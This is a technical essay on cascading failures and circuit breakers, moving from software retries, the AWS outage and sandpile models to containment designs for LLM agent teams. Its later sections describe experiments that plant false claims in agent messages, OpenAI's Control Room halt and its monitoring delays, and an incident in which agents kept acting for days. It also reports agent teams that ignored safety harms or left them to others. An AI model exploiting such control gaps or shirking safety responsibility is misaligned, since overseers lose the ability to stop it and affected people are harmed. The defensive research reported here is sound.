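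Retry limits control how often a program repeats a failed call. Retrying makes sense if a single message got lost, but retries multiply when programs call each other in layers. If each of four layers tries up to three times, one user request can cause 3⁴ = 81 calls to a failing database at the bottom. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes how timeouts and retries in such systems can lead to cascading delays and failures. A common remedy is a retry budget, which might limit retries to 10% of ordinary calls.

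In load shedding, an overloaded service rejects the requests it can't handle, ideally before doing any work on them, so that it can finish the others in time. As in a power grid, some users lose service so the rest can keep it.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Retries can keep a system down long after the original fault has gone. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

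Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each user's program waits one second for an answer and tries up to three times. A brief fault creates a queue with a wait of more than one second, so every request times out and retries raise the load to 2,100 requests a second. The service works at full speed, but only on requests that the senders have already given up on. The queue remains after the fault ends because requests still arrive faster than the service can process them.

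In this example, the service recovers by itself only if it normally receives fewer than 333 requests a second, so that three times its normal traffic is still below its capacity. Between 333 and 1,000, it can run well for months and then collapse after a short disturbance. Its ordinary performance looks the same at 300 requests a second as at 700. To end the collapse, engineers have to cut incoming requests to below 333 a second, wait for the queue to clear, and let traffic return gradually. A 10% retry budget would have prevented the collapse from lasting, because the service would have received at most 770 requests a second.

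Bronson and colleagues, drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, report that metastable failures have caused outages of minutes to hours, even without any broken hardware, configuration error or software bug. The root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues then searched public incident reports and studied 22 such failures in depth, at companies of many sizes.

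Engineers can predict some of these failures. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) presents a simple model that shows whether a system can get stuck in a degraded state. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small-scale copies of a service to find the conditions in which the service is vulnerable. Both methods require engineers to describe the system first, so they can miss feedback loops that nobody knows about.

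### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to a large share of the internet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. These are the main steps, in Pacific time:

1. At 11:48 p.m., two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. All of these services lost access to it at once.
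2. At 2:25 a.m., engineers finished restoring the addresses. By then, a program that manages the physical servers had lost many of its "leases", the records it needs before it can start new virtual machines on a server.
3. The program tried to renew all these leases together. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".
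4. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting the program's hosts, which cleared the queues. All leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.
5. A backlog of network settings then delayed the connection of new virtual machines. Health checks on load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, failed for some machines that were working properly. An automatic breaker took healthy capacity out of service.
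6. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched this breaker off, which ended the connection errors. Most services had recovered by the afternoon, but some clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service, were not restored until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. The lease problem closely matches the definition of a metastable failure, because failed attempts created load that made further attempts fail.

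Breakers both helped and did harm in the same incident. Restricting incoming work let the server manager recover. The health checks tested whether a machine answered, but a machine could fail to answer just because its network settings had not arrived. Results that switched between "healthy" and "unhealthy" added to the load on the checking system, which slowed the checks further and triggered the removal of more capacity. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way. It is also making one system's limit on incoming work depend on the length of the queue.

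### When stopping small cascades makes large ones likelier

AWS's circuit breaker caused damage within hours. In some models, breakers can also cause damage over years by preventing the small failures that would otherwise relieve stress or prompt repairs.

Dobson and colleagues tested this in OPA, the model in which demand grows and engineers upgrade only the lines involved in blackouts. When fewer than ten lines were overloaded, the researchers kept those lines from failing, as a very skilful operator might. Small blackouts became rarer, but the grid therefore received fewer upgrades, and in the long run large blackouts became more common.

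Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, found a similar trade-off in a sandpile model on a network. Every site has three neighbours and can hold two grains. A third grain makes the site topple and send one grain to each neighbour. Each grain sent has a small probability ε of disappearing on the way. A controller can influence only where new grains land. With probability μ, a new grain lands on a full site and starts a cascade.

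In the long run, as many grains must disappear as arrive. Each toppling loses 3ε grains on average, so there must be 1/(3ε) topplings for every grain added, whatever the controller does. If only a share μ of grains start a cascade, the average cascade has

1/(3εμ)

topplings. Fewer cascades therefore have to be larger. Noël and colleagues' equations also give the branching ratio, m = (2 − 6εμ)/(2 + 3εμ), which approaches 1 as the controller avoids more cascades. For ε = 0.05, the results are:

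| Share of new grains that start a cascade (μ) | Average cascade | Branching ratio (m) | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 topplings | 0.79 | 23 |
| 5% | 133 topplings | 0.99 | 8,000 |

Avoiding cascades can thus bring a system close to its critical point when it would otherwise stay well below it. Whether this is worse overall depends on how damage grows with cascade size. If each toppling did the same damage, the average damage from topplings would be equal in both rows. If large cascades do disproportionately more damage, the best policy often lies between the extremes, and a controller may do better to trigger some small cascades on purpose, as ski resorts do with avalanches.

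The result depends on the controller being unable to remove sand. A breaker that discards load, such as one that rejects excess requests, acts more like an increase in ε. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 halves the number of topplings per added grain. The warning therefore applies mainly to breakers that block a cascade but leave the stress in place. An operator of AI agents would run this risk by suppressing minor incidents and then giving the agents more autonomy because so few incidents had occurred.

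### How many links between groups

Designers can decide in advance how closely to connect two groups, instead of cutting links in an emergency. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied two sandpile networks of 2,000 sites each. Each site had three neighbours in its own network and, with probability p, one in the other.

A few links protected both networks. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With more links, the risk rose again, because load could return more easily and each new link increased the amount of sand the sites could hold, making more available for large cascades.

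The best number of links for one network was not the best for both together. The largest system-wide cascades grew as p increased, mostly because the extra links added capacity. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced links within a network with links between networks, keeping capacity constant, the largest cascades hardly grew. Small cascades were most common with many links, so a network owner who wanted to avoid only small cascades would choose isolation.

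Owners can also disagree about the best number of links. When sites in one network had three internal neighbours and sites in the other had four, the network with less capacity was safest at a p of about 0.05, and the other at about 0.3.

The OPA team also studied how the size of a power grid affects blackout risk. According to Claims Journal's *Researchers Find Smaller Power Grids Could Reduce Blackout Risk* (2014), they compared one grid of 1,000 nodes with ten grids of 100, and later used a model of the western US grid, which has more than 16,000 nodes. They found that an intermediate size best balanced the benefit of sharing backup power against the risk of very large blackouts.

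### What field data say about the trade-off

There is little direct evidence that suppressing small blackouts has made large ones more common. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested OPA on a detailed model of the western North American grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, but such a test does not show what a new policy would do. Dobson and colleagues' result depends on a balance between demand and upgrades, and they say it is an open question how close real grids are to that balance.

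It would take a very long time to learn from blackout records whether preventing small blackouts makes very large ones more frequent. Suppose a region has one very large blackout every ten years on average, and a policy of preventing small ones doubles this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 230 years of records from before the policy and another 230 from after it. Pooling 20 similar regions would reduce this to about 11 years before and 11 after, if their blackouts were independent and nothing else changed.

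Market halts don't provide a test either. China's experience suggests that a breaker can bring on the event it is meant to prevent, but this happened within minutes, and the rule was dropped before stress could build up over months or years. The March 2020 halts postponed some selling, but there is no sign that they made the later falls larger.

Software provides the closest support. Retries and automatic failover handle small faults every day, but they have also repeatedly turned short disturbances into long outages. Feedback during the incident causes this, without the slow buildup of stress in the OPA and sandpile models. Public incident reports leave out the many small faults that retries fixed before anyone noticed, so they can't show whether retries do more harm than good overall.

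## Circuit breakers tested in agent systems

Researchers have tried several ways to contain failures among LLM agents, but they appear to have measured the effect of only one on the distribution of cascade sizes. The other trials report averages, such as the share of runs that end with a correct result. The designs involve the same five choices as breakers in markets and grids:

| Design | Signal | Limit | What it cuts | Delay | Reconnection |
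|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim screening | A claim conflicts with confirmed claims | One conflict | The message containing the claim | None, because the check comes before delivery | When the sender has rewritten the message |
| Forced merging | A long discussion with few merges | Well above the average in earlier runs | New branches of the discussion | Until the next step | After one merge |
| One-agent repair | An agent does worse than the agents before it can explain | 0.5 on the researchers' scale | Nothing; it restores the agent's instructions | Until the run has ended | The whole workflow runs again |
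| Safety lead | One agent's tests of the combined work | That agent's judgement | Any part of the work that seems unsafe | Until the agent runs its tests | When the agent is satisfied |
| Central halt | An alert from a monitoring system | Depends on the risk | All further model output in one job | Up to 35 seconds after the order | When the operator allows it |

The repair and the safety lead are breakers only in a loose sense, because they correct work instead of cutting off interaction.

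### Screening messages for false claims

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that checks every message between agents before delivering it:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims. "Sales rose by 12% and we have 300 units in stock" contains two.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed. The record also shows where each claim came from and which others support or contradict it.
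3. The layer accepts claims that follow from confirmed ones and rejects claims that contradict them. It treats the rest as uncertain.
4. In "strict" mode, the layer checks all uncertain claims against a knowledge base. In "balanced" mode, it checks only those from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work. In "speed" mode, it checks none and passes them on with a warning.
5. If the layer rejects a claim, it returns the whole message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a set number of failed attempts, it delivers the message without the rejected claims, so that the work can continue.

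Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three agent frameworks by planting a false claim in a message. They compared it with agents that review their own output, with AGrail, which judges whole messages, and with a guard that checks only whether each message follows a permitted route.

| Protection | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable product | Seconds per usable product |
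|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Layer, speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

AGrail and the route guard kept the error out of most final products, but largely by preventing the agents from finishing. Both would have looked fairly good in a trial that counted only errors.

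The layer's results are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the error, so the result for a single combination can fall below 89%. In the worst combination, the speed mode kept an error presented as company policy out of only 58% of the final products from a team built with the LangGraph framework. The averages also include a plain false claim, which rarely succeeded even without protection. For the two disguised versions alone, the averages fall to 86%, 90% and 93%.

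Stricter checking did not help in LangGraph when the error looked like an urgent security fix, as all three modes kept the error out of 76.7% of products. The modes differ only in how they treat uncertain claims, so the remaining errors probably got through for another reason, such as a mistake in splitting or comparing claims.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection, so detection alone did almost nothing. This version still used about 35,000 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as the unprotected agents. Splitting messages into claims mattered too, since only 40% of final products were free of the error without this step.

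The layer would probably perform worse in ordinary work, because Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, whereas deployed agents make many claims that no database covers. The attacker also did not adapt to the layer. Each group had only a few agents, so the experiment could not test what happens to the largest cascades in a big ecosystem.

### Forcing agents to merge their work

The one design with evidence on cascade sizes is Deficit-Triggered Integration, by Venkatesh and Cui. It makes agents merge their claims when a discussion has grown too far without being brought together. The trigger is

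a · t^b − M > limit

where t is the number of events in the discussion since the last forced merge and M is the number of merges in that period. The constants a and b come from earlier runs with the same layout and type of task. The limit is the average value of the left-hand side at the end of discussions in those runs, plus one standard deviation.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5 and the limit is 2. If no agent merges voluntarily, the first forced merge comes at the 17th event, because 0.5 × √17 is just above 2. A language model then combines the latest claim from each open branch into one, and the agents continue from there. The software resets t to 0 and M to 1, so the next forced merge comes 37 events later.

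The formula counts events rather than disagreements, so a long discussion in which everyone agrees triggers a merge just as early as an equally long dispute. Merging also carries a risk, because a mistake in the combined claim reaches every branch at once.

Task success rose by 2.07% for question answering in a chain and by 12.34% for planning in a mesh. These are relative increases over the success rate without the intervention, so at the study's overall success rate of 48%, they would be about one and six percentage points.

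Cascade sizes still had a heavy tail, but the cutoff came earlier and the largest cascades were smaller. Merging at fixed intervals, by contrast, cut the tail off too soon and distorted its shape. On the curve that Venkatesh and Cui fitted to total effort, halving the cutoff from 57 events to about 28 would make cascades of at least 100 events seven times rarer, and those of at least 300 events about 250 times rarer. The actual effect could be quite different, because the curve greatly underestimates the number of very large cascades.

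This is still not evidence that the design limits cascading failures, because the cascades include useful work and the study's statistics have the inconsistencies described earlier.

Most trials report averages partly because studying rare cascades requires far more data. An experimenter needs about 385 runs with a breaker and 385 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting that a breaker halves the frequency of one-in-1,000 cascades takes about 47,000 cascades with the breaker and as many without. Venkatesh and Cui collected more than that with a small, cheap model, so such trials are feasible.

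### Finding and repairing the faulty agent

An operator can try to find the agent that failed first instead of stopping the whole group. This is difficult because a fault in one agent also makes later agents look worse. REPA, Yu and colleagues' method for predicting how errors travel through a workflow, can correct for this. It measures how much each agent's work has deteriorated, subtracts the part attributable to earlier agents, and selects the agent with the largest remainder.

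For example, suppose the first agent in a chain is healthy, the second has deteriorated by 0.8, and the third by 0.9. If the third agent normally inherits all of the second's deterioration, its remainder is only 0.1. The second agent's remainder is 0.8, so it is the one to repair.

Yu and colleagues disabled a known agent to test whether REPA could find it. REPA succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest visible change. REPA also had fewer false positives, 5% compared with 23%.

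They then disabled agents in six workflows and allowed each repair method to restore the instructions of at most one agent. Restoring the agent selected by REPA raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of the healthy workflows. But a disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is much easier to recognise than a plausible wrong figure. REPA also compares the faulty run with a healthy run on the same question, and an operator would rarely have a healthy run during an incident.

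Yu and colleagues' main result, a 19-percentage-point gain in accuracy with 16% more tokens, comes from a separate test with no planted fault. REPA chose one agent to receive documents relevant to the question, and the results were compared with those of agents that received none. This shows that REPA can identify a good place to add information, but not that it can contain a cascade. Neither test measured how far errors spread after the repair.

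### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

A circuit breaker doesn't work if every agent leaves it to another agent to trip it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

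Teams often chose less safely than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Tests of a model alone, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

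Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' logs and record whether anyone tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, and when their agents saw a problem outside their own part of the work, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. The table shows how much each change improved the sepsis program, averaged over the models, and how much of that gain the three behaviours explain.

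| Change from the ordinary team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which stated the safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more.

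Only the combination worked reliably, but it still left an 8-point gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. Mutual critique did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager, even when the instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system.

The combination also improved the 10th percentile of the results, which comes closer to testing for rare failures than an average does. But with about 30 runs per condition, the 10th percentile depends on roughly the three worst runs. A failure that happens in 1% of runs would be absent from 74% of samples that size. The trial also measured the quality of the finished program, not how many agents a failure reached.

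A safety lead could itself start cascades, because its permission to change any file makes it central, like the hubs in Xie and colleagues' star layouts. If the lead runs on the same model as the rest of the team, it may also miss the same errors.

Team layout alone doesn't determine how well a group contains a faulty message. LangGraph and another framework, CrewAI, both have a star layout. When Xie and colleagues presented an error as company policy, it affected every final product in LangGraph but only 32% to 52% of them in CrewAI, depending on the task. Layout can matter even when all agents receive the same error. In Yu and colleagues' tests, such an error lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points in one mesh, but by only 6 in a workflow that used the same model and had rounds of feedback.

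### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI operates a circuit breaker called Control Room across its research systems. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the models under study. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

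OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. One is an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly a failure spreads. If the number of affected agents doubles every d seconds, it grows during a delay of T seconds by a factor of

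2^(T/d)

The table compares a 35-second delay with a 30-minute one, the time a person might take to investigate an alert.

| Doubling time | Growth in 35 seconds | Growth in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11-fold | Until no agents are left to affect |
| 1 minute | 50% | Until no agents are left to affect |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 64-fold |
| 30 minutes | 1.4% | 2-fold |

The delay also determines where to set the limit. Suppose an operator wants to keep a cascade below 1,000 agents and needs 35 seconds to stop it. If the number of affected agents doubles every five minutes, the breaker can wait until the cascade has reached about 920 agents. If it doubles every ten seconds, the breaker has to trip at about 88 agents.

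The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt. If the monitoring system takes two minutes to detect a failure that doubles every five minutes, the cascade grows by 43% before it stops, rather than the 8% it would grow with instant detection. In the July 2026 incident, a halt within 35 seconds of the first message would have prevented almost everything, but detection was slow and the agents used their message board for days.

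Delay also makes errors harder to correct, because other work builds on them. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step of a workflow, the agents had produced one round of work containing it, compared with an average of 3.9 rounds when the correction came at the sixth step.

Stopping a model's output does not undo what its agents have already done. Programs an agent started may keep running, and files and messages remain for other agents to find, as happened after the July incident. Operators need to clean up shared storage before they let agents resume.

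OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This is close to a rule for reconnection. OpenAI describes complete safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it has not yet reached. The proposal covers training, so operators of deployed agents would need a separate rule.

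### False alarms and interrupted tasks

A breaker that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous jobs and 1% of the others, so it raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Stopping every flagged job is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous job continue does more than about 12 times as much harm as interrupting a job.

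If losses are heavy-tailed, the average loss in a company's own records will usually be lower than the true average, which makes halts look less worthwhile than they are.

Breakers triggered by cascade size have a similar problem. In the branching model with m = 0.9, a breaker with a limit of 100 failures would stop about 1,700 cascades for every one that would have reached 1,000. At m = 0.99, it would stop only about four for every one. The same limit can therefore be wasteful in one ecosystem and sensible in another that is closer to its critical point.

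Asking a person to confirm each alarm reduces unnecessary halts but takes time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI introduced a rule in August 2026 that stops a flagged process unless staff establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Stopping undecided cases is a sensible default, but a failure that doubles every five minutes could grow 64-fold while staff investigate. Pausing the process before investigating would avoid this, but it would also interrupt processes that are working properly.

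Interrupting an agent can itself cause damage. An agent stopped during a money transfer may have debited one account but not yet credited the other. Xie and colleagues mention travel-booking agents whose parallel bookings conflict after a flight is cancelled, because the system has no way to roll them back. A breaker could let each agent finish its current transaction before stopping it, but if this takes 20 seconds and the failure doubles every 10 seconds, the cascade will be four times as large. If the system kept a record of how to undo each step, the breaker could stop agents immediately.

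If the Control Room breaker fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the research jobs it covers until service returns. This prevents a model from escaping control by disabling the breaker, but it also means that one fault can stop all of these jobs at once, a common-cause failure built into the design. That may be acceptable for research, but a hospital that relied on agents to schedule operations would need staff or a separate system to take over. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's services for customers, which have their own shutdown procedures.

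### Breakers for agents with different owners

In all these designs, one operator can see and stop every agent, but an ecosystem with many owners has no such operator. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require each party to secure the systems it controls. The parties would be the developers of frontier models, the companies that host them, the organisations that offer them to users, and the users.

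When each owner runs its own circuit breaker, it is clear who must protect each system, but a cascade can stay below every owner's limit. Suppose 50 companies each have a breaker that trips when ten of their agents fail in the same hour. If a false claim causes four agents to fail at every company, 200 agents fail and no breaker trips. A shared count with a limit of 100 would detect the problem, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as a failure and report failures to each other or to a third party.

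A company that hosts a model is better placed to notice the pattern because it serves agents from many owners. It could also stop all of those agents quickly, but this would interrupt healthy agents along with faulty ones and would not affect agents that run on other models or on downloaded copies. Hosts may also be reluctant to cut off paying customers on weak evidence.

The operator of a shared service, such as a code repository or a marketplace, can intervene more narrowly by blocking messages or purchases through its own service while agents continue with other work. Hugging Face ended the July attack on its systems this way, by shutting the agents out. But agents may move to another channel, so several services would have to act at about the same time. Even US financial markets, with their long-established rules, halted shares and index futures about a minute apart in March 2020.

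If any participant can trip a shared breaker by reporting failures, an attacker or a competitor could halt thousands of agents with false reports. Requiring reports from several independent owners would make this harder but add delay. As a compromise, a single credible report could slow traffic for a few minutes, while a full stop would require wider agreement. If spread depends on the number of messages, slowing traffic to a quarter of its normal rate would extend a doubling time of ten seconds to about 40, giving the owners four times as long to decide on a full stop before the cascade reached the same size.
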